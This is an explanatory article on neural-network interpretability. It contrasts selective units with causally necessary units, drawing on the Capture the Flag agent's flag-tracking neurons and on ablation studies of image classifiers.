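# Selective units and causally necessary units in trained agents

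## What do "selective" and "necessary" mean for a unit in a network?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small computing elements, called units or neurons. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works often look for selective units, which have a recognisable pattern of activity. For example, a unit may be active for pictures of buses and little else, or, in a program that plays a video game, while a teammate holds the flag. A unit is necessary if removing its contribution changes the network's behaviour. Researchers can establish that a unit is selective by recording its activity, but they have to intervene in the network to establish that the unit is necessary.

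Both ideas have a history in neuroscience. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, recount that neuroscientists long concentrated on single neurons with clearly defined tuning, partly because recording techniques were limited. Silencing one chosen neuron is hard in an animal but easy in an artificial network, so researchers can test directly how much the clearly tuned units matter. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, described a neuron that was active if and only if a teammate held the flag, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that selectivity predicts a unit's importance poorly in image classifiers.

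### The parts of a trained agent

A unit multiplies each input by a connection strength (a weight), adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The output is the unit's activation. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative sums into zero. Units form layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden layers.

Networks that process images or game boards usually have convolutional layers. A convolutional filter is a small set of weights that the network applies repeatedly across the image. This produces a grid of activations, one for each place, called a channel or feature map. Because one filter produces the whole grid, researchers often treat a channel as a single unit. Morcos and colleagues use "unit" for both individual neurons and channels, and when they remove a channel, they remove all of it.

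A recurrent network also has a memory. At each time step, it computes new activations from the current input and its activations from the previous step. The activations it carries forward make up its hidden state. A unit in the hidden state can therefore stay active after the event that activated it is no longer on the screen.

An agent is a system that acts step by step in an environment, such as a game. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. In the agents discussed here, a neural network computes those probabilities, and reinforcement learning sets the network's weights. The agent receives a number, the reward, when things go well or badly. Training aims for a policy with the highest expected return, which is the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement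 learning methods, the agent plays a batch of episodes and the training program then adjusts the weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this adjustment makes actions that led to high returns more likely and actions that led to low returns less likely.

The reward is a single number that measures how well the learner did, without specifying what the right output would have been. For this reason, *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as a weaker form of supervised learning. The reward also doesn't specify what any hidden unit should respond to. If a unit comes to follow the position of the flag, that is a by-product of training, and somebody has to discover it afterwards.

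### Measures of selectivity

Selectivity is how strongly a unit's activation differs between one condition, such as an image class or a game state, and the others. To measure it, researchers record the unit's activation over many images or moments, label each with its true condition, and compare the activations across conditions.

Morcos and colleagues adapted a class selectivity index from systems neuroscience. Take the unit's mean activation for each class, let m be the highest of these means, and let r be the mean over all the other classes. Then

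index = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit with a mean activation of 0.9 for buses and 0.1 for everything else scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A score of 0 means that the unit has the same mean activation for every class, and a score of 1 means that it is active for one class only. For a channel, *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) specifies averaging over the grid after the non-linear function. The order matters because the scale from 0 to 1 assumes that no mean is negative. The measure was built for image classifiers and does not transfer to every agent. Units in a recurrent hidden state often take negative values, and means of 0.5 and −0.4 would give a score of 9.

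Morcos and colleagues also note that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. If a unit's activation is always 0.1 for the first of ten classes, 0.2 for the second, and so on up to 1.0, the activation identifies the class without error. Yet m is 1.0, r is 0.5, and the index is only 0.33. The index can also be high for a unit that responds to few pictures of its preferred class, because it depends only on averages. A unit whose activation is 9 on one bus picture in ten and 0 on the other nine has a mean of 0.9 for buses and can still score 0.8.

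A more direct approach treats the unit as a detector. The researcher chooses a threshold, predicts "my teammate holds the flag" whenever the activation exceeds it and the opposite otherwise, and counts how often the prediction is right. This accuracy figure can mislead because it depends on how common the state is. If teammates hold the flag 10% of the time, a detector that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time.

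The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve does not depend on a choice of threshold or on how common the state is. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of true cases that the detector catches against the share of other cases in which it raises a false alarm. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen moment with the state has a higher activation than a randomly chosen moment without it. Suppose the activations are 0.9 and 0.4 with the flag, and 0.5 and 0.1 without. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the area is 0.75. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means the unit's activation is always higher with the state than without it.

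The area under the curve doesn't account for how rare a state is. Suppose a class makes up one image in a thousand, and a unit's activation exceeds a threshold for 95% of the images in that class and 5% of the others. The unit's area under the curve can be about 0.99, but about 98% of the images above the threshold belong to other classes. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, raise a similar objection to the class selectivity index and argue that hits and false alarms describe a single unit better.

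Mutual information is the most general of these measures. The entropy H(X) of a state X is the uncertainty about it, in bits, and the mutual information with an activation Y is the amount by which knowing Y reduces that uncertainty: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It detects the unit with ten evenly spaced levels, which carries 3.3 bits if the classes are equally common. It also detects a unit that sits at 0.5 when the teammate holds the flag and otherwise at 0 or 1 equally often, even though the area under the curve for that unit is 0.5, the chance value. However, mutual information does not show which classes the unit separates from each other, and it is small for rare states even when the unit identifies them perfectly. A state that holds 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so no unit can carry more than that about it. Mutual information also requires estimating probabilities from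 a finite recording, which is harder than taking a mean.

Selectivity and necessity, as used here, describe one unit at a time. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from many activations together. Jaderberg and colleagues used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. A successful probe shows that the information is present somewhere in those activations, but not that any one unit is selective.

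### Ablation and importance

Ablation, or lesioning, removes a unit's influence from a trained network by overwriting its activation while leaving the weights unchanged. Morcos and colleagues explain that the activation must no longer depend on the input, but this leaves open what value to write in its place, and no value is neutral. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that transformers, the networks behind language models, have no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to write something.

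Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual ways to replace a unit's activation. Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average activation over a set of inputs. Resampling ablation, which they call interchange ablation, sets it to the unit's activation on a different input.

Each method of ablation has its own side effects. Consider a unit that is 0 while the teammate holds the flag, which is a tenth of the time, and 1 otherwise. Zero ablation would feed the rest of the network the "flag held" value all the time instead of deleting the information. Mean ablation would write 0.9, a value the unit never takes. Resampling would write a value the unit does take, but from the wrong moment, and nine times out of ten that value is 1, so usually nothing would change. In a recurrent agent, experimenters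 must also decide whether to overwrite the unit once or at every step, since after a single overwrite the unit can recover its value from the rest of the hidden state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such interventions can create activations unlike any the network normally produces, and recommends testing them on many inputs and against controls.

A unit's importance is the change in a stated measure after ablation. For an image classifier, the measure is usually accuracy or loss (the error that training minimises). For an agent, it may be the total reward, the share of games won, or the policy itself. One way to compare two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of P(a) log (P(a)/Q(a)), where P is the intact agent's probabilities and Q is those after ablation. If ablation moves an agent from 90% "left" and 10% "right" to 60% and 40%, the divergence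 is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). "Left" is still the more likely action, so comparing only the top choice would show no change. Averaging can also hide an effect. If that shift occurs in 2% of moments and the policy is otherwise unchanged, the mean divergence over the game is below 0.005.

Removing any part of a network may lower its performance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore compare ablating chosen components of a language model with ablating a random set of the same size and type. They subtract the accuracy after the targeted ablation from the accuracy after the random one, then divide by the intact model's accuracy. If accuracy is 0.80 for the intact model, 0.76 after the random ablation and 0.60 after the targeted one, the result is (0.76 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.2. Without the random ablation, one would blame the chosen components for the whole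 drop from 0.80 to 0.60.

### Information, influence and necessity

Suppose a unit's activity almost perfectly separates the moments when a teammate holds the flag from all others. This recording shows only that the unit carries information about the flag. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that is present in a network from information that later computations use. For example, if every outgoing weight of the unit were zero, the unit would be just as selective, but nothing downstream would receive its signal.

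A unit has influence if some change to it changes behaviour. Steering tests for influence by setting the unit's activation to a chosen value to push the agent towards a chosen action or goal. Say the unit normally ranges from 0 to 1, and setting it to 5 sends the agent running home. This shows that the unit can affect the agent's actions, but it may make no difference in ordinary play, because its effect at normal values may be too weak to alter a single choice. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list this as a common gap in interpretability research: an intervention that shifts the output shows that the component is sufficient to shift it, but other pathways may produce the same behaviour without it.

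*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Few results are that clean, so a workable definition is relative. A unit is necessary if ablating it changes behaviour, given a stated kind of ablation, measure and set of situations. Any unit that is necessary in this sense also has influence, since ablation is itself a change to the unit, but a unit can have influence without being necessary.

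Joshi and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a unit is necessary if a particular output on a particular input would have been different without it. An average over a thousand games cannot establish this. In a simulated game, researchers can come close to testing it by restoring a saved moment, fixing the random numbers, and running the agent once with the unit and once without it. They must still specify what else stays the same between the two runs.

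A unit can therefore be selective, necessary, both or neither. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes parts of an image-processing network that hold readable information but have no effect on the output, and parts that affect the output although a probe recovers little information from them. The examples below are invented, and "selective" in them means selective for who holds the flag.

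| | Necessary | Not necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Selective** | Active only while a teammate holds the flag; without it the agent stops escorting the carrier. | Active only while a teammate holds the flag; without it the agent escorts the carrier as before. |
| **Not selective** | Follows the distance to the nearest wall, whoever has the flag; without it the agent gets stuck in corners. | Varies with the colour of the floor; without it the agent plays as before. |

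The unit that tracks the walls counts as unselective only because nobody sorted its activations by distance. A unit's place in the table can also depend on the kind of ablation. A unit whose activation is always 0.7 isn't selective for anything, but zero ablation may still ruin the agent's play because the later layers were trained with that constant input. Mean ablation would leave the activation at 0.7, so the same unit would appear unnecessary.

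## What did the Capture the Flag study show about single neurons?

The neuron that is active if and only if a teammate holds the flag belongs to For The Win (FTW), an agent that DeepMind trained to play a team video game. Jaderberg and colleagues described the agent and its neurons in a 2018 preprint, and *Science* published a version of the study in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. The preprint gives good evidence that a few neurons are selective, but it contains no experiment testing whether the agent needs them.

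### The game and the agent

In Capture the Flag, two teams play for five minutes on a map that changes from game to game. During training, each team had two players. A player scores by touching the opposing team's flag, carrying it home and running into their own flag while it is at its base. Players can tag opponents, who return to their own base after a delay. A tagged carrier drops the flag, which is "stray" until somebody touches it. A player who touches their own team's stray flag sends it back to base, while an opponent who touches it picks it up.

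The agent receives a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels 15 times a second, over a game of 4,500 steps. The image shows the scene from the agent's own position and includes a display of the flags' status. In a game of two against two, if the display shows that someone has taken the opposing flag and the agent isn't carrying it, the teammate must be. A neuron that tracks whether the teammate has the flag could therefore get most of its accuracy from the display, without any inference about a teammate who is out of sight.

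A convolutional network encodes each image and passes the result to two recurrent networks, which Jaderberg and colleagues call cores. The fast core computes a new hidden state at every step. The slow core updates its state once every few steps. This interval started between 5 and 20 steps, and training adjusted it. The fast core's inputs are the encoded image, the previous action, the previous reward and the slow core's output. Both cores can also use an external memory.

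A linear layer turns the fast core's hidden state into the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. The agent draws a random vector z, the latent variable, from that distribution, and further layers compute the action probabilities from z. The slow core forecasts z for the steps ahead, and training penalises the fast core for departing far from that forecast.

A neuron in the fast core can affect the current action only through μ and σ. If the weight from the neuron to the mean of one component of z is w, changing the neuron's activation by Δ moves that mean by wΔ. If σ is 1 and wΔ is 0.1, the shift is small compared with the random variation that the agent adds at every step, although small shifts in the same direction over hundreds of steps might still add up. A neuron in the slow core influences the action less directly, because its activation has to pass through the fast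 core first.

### What the probes found

Jaderberg and colleagues first studied the hidden state as a whole. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one at five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future (at most 1.3 seconds either way, at the agent's 15 steps a second). This made 200 features, and the game engine supplied the true answers. For each feature, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the hidden states of both cores, using 4.5 million game situations, the number of steps in 1,000 full games.

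The researchers took two precautions with their probes, at least one of which is missing from the search for single neurons. First, they tested each probe on whole games that were not used to train it. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a probe tested on frames from its own training games could do well just because it had been fitted to neighbouring frames. Second, they used "balanced" logistic regression, which normally means that the rarer answer gets more weight. If a state holds in 2% of situations, each example of it counts 49 times as much as each counterexample, so a probe gains nothing by always predicting "no". They reported the results as areas under the ROC curve rather than accuracies.

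For the state "both flags are stray", the area was 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for a baseline agent that had learned by playing against copies of itself, with rewards set by hand. Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained FTW agent with random weights, a sensible control because even a random network passes on some of the information in its input. During training, information about the agent's own base appeared first, then information about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later information about tagging and the teammate's situation.

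In the preprint, an agent has "knowledge" of a feature if a probe can decode that feature accurately. By this definition, an agent can have knowledge that never affects what it does.

Another analysis mapped the hidden state using t-SNE, a method that places similar activation patterns close together on a flat map. The patterns clustered by combinations of flag status, the type of room the agent was in and whether it was waiting to return to play. A further analysis, which Jaderberg and colleagues call a neural response map, takes each neuron's mean activation when a feature is true and subtracts its mean when the feature is false. This simple measure of selectivity across all the neurons led to the question of whether some of them could represent a game state on their own.

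### The search for single neurons

To find such neurons, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games, or 450,000 steps, in which the agent played against Bot 3, a scripted opponent of medium strength. For a given game state, they then fitted a decision tree of depth one, which tests only whether one neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. The test divides the recorded steps into two groups, and the tree predicts the more common value of the game state in each group.

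The fitting procedure chooses the neuron and threshold that make the two groups as uniform as possible, which means the lowest average Gini impurity, weighted by group size. If the state holds in a share p of a group's steps, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 if the steps are all alike and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. If the resulting tree was right in more than 97% of the steps, Jaderberg and colleagues called the neuron "distinctly selective".

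Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues found four highly selective neurons in the FTW agent and two in the baseline agent. Their preprint mentions one that responds to whether the teammate holds the opponents' flag and one that responds to whether an opponent holds the agent's own flag. *Capture the Flag*, their 2019 DeepMind post about the *Science* paper, also shows one that responds to whether the agent is respawning (waiting to return after a tag). The preprint likens the teammate neuron to concept cells, neurons in the human brain that respond to one person or thing in many different forms.

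The procedure returns only the best neuron for each state. If a second neuron followed the teammate's flag with an accuracy of 96%, the tree would still pick the first, and the second would not appear in the results. So when the preprint describes a state as represented by a single neuron, the tree supports the claim that one neuron is enough to read off the state, but not that the other neurons lack the information. If another neuron also carries it, the agent might still be able to use that information after the first neuron is removed.

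### How demanding is a 97% bar?

Whether high accuracy is informative about a neuron depends on how often the state occurs. If a state holds in 2% of steps, a rule that always outputs "no" is right 98% of the time and meets the accuracy threshold without using any neuron's activity.

A decision tree can turn into this rule. Suppose the state holds in 200 of 10,000 steps, and a neuron exceeds some threshold in 1,000 steps. The state holds in 150 of those 1,000 steps and in 50 of the other 9,000. Splitting the steps at this threshold lowers the average impurity from 0.039 to 0.035, so the fitting procedure may well choose it. But "no" is the more common answer in both groups, so the tree predicts "no" everywhere and scores 98%. The neuron then counts as distinctly selective, even though the state is absent in 85% of the steps where the neuron exceeds the threshold.

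The same problem affects any state that holds in less than 3% of the steps. Always answering that the state is absent would be right more than 97% of the time. The tree can never do worse than that on the data used to fit it, because it predicts the majority answer in each group, so the winning neuron would pass whatever it responded to.

The preprint does not show directly whether this happened, because it does not report how often each game state occurred. Jaderberg and colleagues use the word "balanced" only for the probes, and they give the tree's accuracy over 100 × 4,500 steps, which suggests that every recorded step counted once. Other results in the preprint allow a rough estimate for the teammate's flag. In matches between two humans and two FTW agents, the agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than the humans, so they must have captured at least 16. Each agent's teammate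 captured about half of them, or 8 per game.

The teammate neuron probably did not pass only because the teammate rarely held the flag. Three per cent of a five-minute game is 9 seconds, so for the teammate to hold the flag for less time than that, each of the 8 trips would have to take little more than a second. That is implausible because the bases are usually at opposite ends of a maze. Even without opponents, two FTW agents scored 37 flags in a match, or one every 8 seconds. The recordings used to find the neurons came from games against scripted bots, so the figures could differ, but FTW agents won practically all their games against Bot 3 and presumably carried plenty of flags. There is no comparable estimate for the other three neurons.

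Suppose the teammate holds the flag 10% of the time. A neuron that scores above 97% must then carry real information, but it could still fall well short of being active "if and only if" the teammate has the flag. It could be wrong on up to 135 steps in each game. If all the errors were misses, the neuron could be inactive in 30% of the steps in which the teammate had the flag. If they were all false alarms, the teammate could be without the flag in 23% of the steps in which the neuron was active.

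Jaderberg and colleagues have better evidence than the bar itself. For each selected neuron, they plot the distribution of activations in each game situation and give the neuron's accuracy. Each distribution covers only one condition, so a rare state can't make the separation look better than it is. They could easily have added the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, the two numbers a reader needs to check "if and only if".

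### How the neurons emerged

After about 45,000 training games, the hidden state already contained the information that a teammate held the flag, but it was spread over many neurons. By around 200,000 of the roughly 450,000 training games, a single neuron distinguished well whether a teammate held the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues call this change a disentangling of the game state and report that it was most pronounced in the FTW agent.

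The timing gives only weak support to the idea that concentrating the information made the agent better. A graph in Jaderberg and colleagues' post shows the FTW agent's Elo rating (a score calculated from wins and losses) passing that of the average human player at around 100,000 games and that of strong human players at around 180,000. Much of the improvement therefore came while the information was, as far as anyone reported, still distributed or only partly concentrated.

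The agents' behaviour also makes it harder to tell what the neuron for a teammate holding the flag did. Jaderberg and colleagues sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types. One of these, following a teammate, became very prominent midway through training and then mostly disappeared, and the preprint describes the agents as having discarded the habit of following a teammate who carries the flag. Yet the trained agents still had the neuron, so it apparently outlasted the most obvious use for it, escorting the carrier. It may have served some other behaviour, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear after the teammate scores, or no behaviour at all.

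The baseline agent was weaker than the FTW agent and had only two highly selective neurons, but the two agents also differed in several other ways. The FTW agent had two recurrent cores instead of one, it trained in a population of 30 different agents, and its rewards evolved during training. Any of these differences could produce both better play and more selective neurons without the neurons causing the better play.

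The FTW agents and the baseline also differed in their rewards. Thirteen game events can earn an agent a reward, including "teammate picked up the flag". In the FTW agents, each event started with a nonzero reward, and training changed the rewards by 20% at a time, so they never reached zero. The baseline used the game's default points, which give nothing when a teammate or an opponent picks up the flag. Since the fast core receives the previous reward as an input, an FTW agent got a signal just after its teammate took the flag, but the baseline agent did not. A recurrent neuron could switch on at that signal and stay on. This might explain part of the difference between four neurons and two, regardless of how useful the neurons were for choosing actions.

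### From the neuron to the action

Two other parts of the preprint can look like evidence about the neurons' causal role. The first is a set of saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change to each pixel x in the current image would change some quantity f in the network. Jaderberg and colleagues calculated this as the size of the gradient ∂f/∂x. They made maps for the agent's policy, its value function (its estimate of the reward still to come) and each of the four selective neurons.

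The maps for the neuron that follows whether an opponent holds the flag show its sensitivity shifting during one episode. At first, the neuron was sensitive to the pixels showing the opponent with the flag. Two steps later, it was sensitive to both opponents. After another two steps, the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, and the sensitivity had moved to the on-screen information. This suggests that the neuron combines several visual cues for the same fact rather than responding to one patch of the screen.

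But the maps show how the pixels affect the neuron, while necessity concerns what the neuron affects. Comparing the neuron's map with the policy's map does not show whether the policy depends on the neuron. Suppose a network has two neurons, a and b, that both respond to the opponent carrying the flag, and a policy that depends only on b. The maps for a and for the policy would both highlight the carrier, so someone comparing them might wrongly think that a passes the information on to the policy. The gradient of the policy with respect to a, ∂π/∂a, would reveal the mistake in this example because it would be zero.

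The word "ablation" is a second source of confusion. In the preprint's ablation studies, Jaderberg and colleagues left out parts of the agent's design or training and then trained a new agent. In the version of the game without opponents, the full FTW agents scored 37 flags per match. Agents without the two timescales scored 23. Agents that also had the game's default points in place of evolved rewards scored 14, and agents that in addition trained only against themselves scored 9. These large differences show that the design choices affect what an agent learns, but a newly trained agent has different weights throughout, so the comparison can't isolate any neuron's contribution.

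In one experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues interfered with agents after training. FTW agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts to tag an opponent, compared with 48% for humans. To test how much this advantage mattered, the researchers randomly discarded some of the agents' tags without retraining them. Reducing accuracy to 40% lowered the agents' chance of beating a team of Bot 3 players from about 100% to 90%. The experiment resembled a lesion study, but it altered the agents' output and left all their neurons intact.

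Jaderberg and colleagues nonetheless end the preprint with a causal claim, that the trained agents' highly compressed representation of the game state "enabled them to execute complex behavioural motifs". Even without experiments on neurons, it is plausible that the agents' behaviour depended on some representation of the flags. An agent that never took account of the flags would be unlikely to beat strong human players, and its information about them has to be somewhere in the network. The link to the compressed form is doubtful, because nothing in the preprint rules out that the policy relies on a distributed version of the same information, like the one the agent had at 45,000 games, or that it reads the flag display afresh at each step.

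The neurons could also be supporting the network's value function, which is computed from the same latent variable z as the policy. A teammate holding the flag is a good predictor of reward, because FTW agents are rewarded when a teammate scores. Training would therefore favour a neuron that tracks whether a teammate has the flag, even if the policy made little use of it. The value function helps to adjust the weights during training but plays no part in choosing actions afterwards, so such a neuron could be useful for learning and still be unnecessary for play.

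Deciding between these possibilities would require overwriting a neuron in a trained agent and watching what the agent does. The preprint and its supplement report no such test, and neither does the 2019 post, which describes neurons that "code directly" for important game states. At least two members of the team knew the technique. Ari Morcos and Neil Rabinowitz had also worked on the study of image classifiers that Morcos and Barrett presented in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* in March 2018.

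## In image classifiers, does removing the most selective units do the most damage?

Removing the most selective units generally does not do the most damage, if damage means worse performance across all classes. In an image-classifier study presented in March 2018, Morcos and Barrett found almost no link between how selective a unit is and how much removing it harms the network. Later experiments that measured accuracy on single classes did find a link, but it is weak, and many selective units can be removed with little effect even by this measure.

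### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues trained three networks, all with ReLU units. The smallest, a fully connected network with two hidden layers, classified handwritten digits from MNIST. An 11-layer convolutional network classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The largest, a 50-layer convolutional network, classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

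The researchers set one unit or channel at a time to zero for every image and measured the change in test loss, the error on images that the network had not seen in training. They then compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity index using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if ranking the units by selectivity gives the same order as ranking them by damage, −1 if it gives the reverse order, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

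On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer and found that most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, while the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

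Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information to check that their findings were not due to the class selectivity index. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of how much damage removing a unit would do. The results were slightly less consistent, though, with some relationship between the two in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

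Researchers who shrink networks by deleting channels have still had success predicting damage with a simple measure, the sum of the absolute values of a channel's weights. This sum was uncorrelated with selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated with it in the CIFAR-10 network.

The ablations alone don't support the suggestion by Morcos and colleagues that highly selective units might harm a network. Removing a harmful unit would lower the loss, but a correlation near or below zero between selectivity and ablation damage shows only that removing selective units raises the loss no more than removing others.

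They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as curves or wheels. This matters for the Capture the Flag neurons because "my teammate holds the flag" is more like a feature than a class. A class is one of the answers a classifier can give, whereas the teammate holding the flag is not one of the agent's actions but a fact that could influence many of them.

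### Mean ablation and memorised labels

Morcos and colleagues chose zero ablation after comparing it with mean ablation on CIFAR-10. As they removed more channels, mean ablation did significantly more damage, even though it keeps each channel at its typical level.

A likely reason is that many ReLU units output zero for most images, so later layers often receive a zero from them and rarely receive the mean. If so, zero ablation barely changes a very selective unit's activation except on the few images it responds to, so removing the unit can do damage on only a few images.

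The same study linked reliance on single units to memorising. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the training labels, so that a network could learn the shuffled ones only by memorising them, and then removed units in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels generally lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks all trained on the true labels, the five most accurate on new images were more robust to removal than the five least accurate. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

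Batch normalisation, a training method that rescales the activations in each layer, made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to the removal of channels and lowered the channels' class selectivity. This is the stronger evidence that selectivity might be harmful, but batch normalisation also changes much else about a network. Only training networks directly for or against selectivity can isolate the effect of selectivity.

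### Overall damage and damage to one class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit removals but recorded accuracy for each class. They trained the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet18 separately on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the units in that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, although none lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

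The two measures differ because of simple arithmetic. If every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_C) / C

Here d₁ is the drop for class 1 and C is the number of classes. A loss of 50 points on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or 0.14 points. Removing a unit that lowers accuracy on every class by one point lowers overall accuracy by 1 point, seven times as much. For the bed unit, youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, half of the overall drop. The drop in overall accuracy therefore tends to be larger for units that help every class a little, and a class-selective unit is unlikely to be one of them.

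Zhou and colleagues found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that removing a more selective unit did less damage to overall accuracy. However, it did more damage to accuracy on the class that suffered most. This second relationship is not strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, give a correlation of about −0.22 for it (negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change). They add that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant.

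Averaging over classes also explains less in the smaller networks. With ten classes, removing a unit on which one class depended entirely could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which would be easy to see. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found a unit of roughly this kind in a tiny MNIST network with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, and most of the loss fell on the digit 1. Removing another unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points because four digits depended on it. In the much wider MNIST network that Morcos and colleagues used, many highly selective units had almost no effect on the loss, and averaging over ten classes can't account for that.

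The drop in the worst-hit class can be sizeable by chance, because it is the largest of many. Suppose removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 4% of images, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 test images per class, as in Places, the worst-hit of 365 classes would lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy by chance. With 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, it would lose about 9. A drop of 5 points would therefore mean little, but the waterfall result is far beyond this range.

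Zhou and colleagues ran a control that addresses much of this problem. They removed random directions in activation space, each a mixture of many units, and again recorded the damage to the worst-hit class. Removing a single unit damaged its worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, even though picking the worst-hit class could inflate both figures by chance in the same way.

Removing a unit does not always do the most damage to the class it prefers. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. It was right for 38% of units from networks it had not seen, which is far above chance but less than half. For a unit that prefers beds, the fair test is to choose scenes with beds before removing the unit, then measure accuracy on them.

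### Removing sets of units

Removing several units together can reveal a dependence that single removals miss. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit would most reduce accuracy on a chosen class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did a similar experiment on VGG-16, a convolutional network they had trained on Places. For each class, they measured how accurately the network told that class from all the others, where chance is 50%. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much this accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. They ranked the units on training images and tested the removals on different images,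 which guards against picking units that had seemed important by luck.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units lowered accuracy on the ski-resort class to 64.0%. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, whereas removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

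These results show that recognition of a class can depend on a small set of units. Bau and colleagues ranked the units by how much damage removing them did, so the results don't show that the most selective units make up that set. They report that important units were mostly more active for the classes that depended on them. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which appear in many scenes. Across the layer, units that were important to more classes tended to match a recognisable concept better. A unit that detects snow may therefore be useful because it isn't specific to one class.

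In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) chose their groups of units by activity instead. They studied AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet. For a given class, they sorted each layer's units by selectivity, measured as the mean activation for that class minus the mean for other classes, and cut the list into four equal parts. They then divided each part into four by average activation over all images. This gave 16 groups of equal size per layer, so removing one group could not do more damage just because it had more units.

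The researchers set one group at a time to zero and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. In all four networks, the group that was both highly selective and highly active was the most damaging to remove. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other groups mattered, while in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 several others did. The effect also varied by class. Removing the most damaging group in one AlexNet layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, but "junco", a kind of bird, fell by no more than 60 whichever group was removed.

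Hayne and colleagues also trained a probe on each group. The probes identified the class well from groups that were much more active for it than for other classes, but also from groups that were much less active for it. Removing the less active groups, however, had no effect on the classifier's recognition of the class.

The role of activity makes sense under zero ablation, because setting a unit with activation a and outgoing weight w to zero removes aw from the next unit's input. The class selectivity index doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. A unit with mean activations of 9 and 1 scores 0.8, as does a unit with means of 0.09 and 0.01. If their outgoing weights are equal, removing the first unit changes the next layer's input a hundred times as much.

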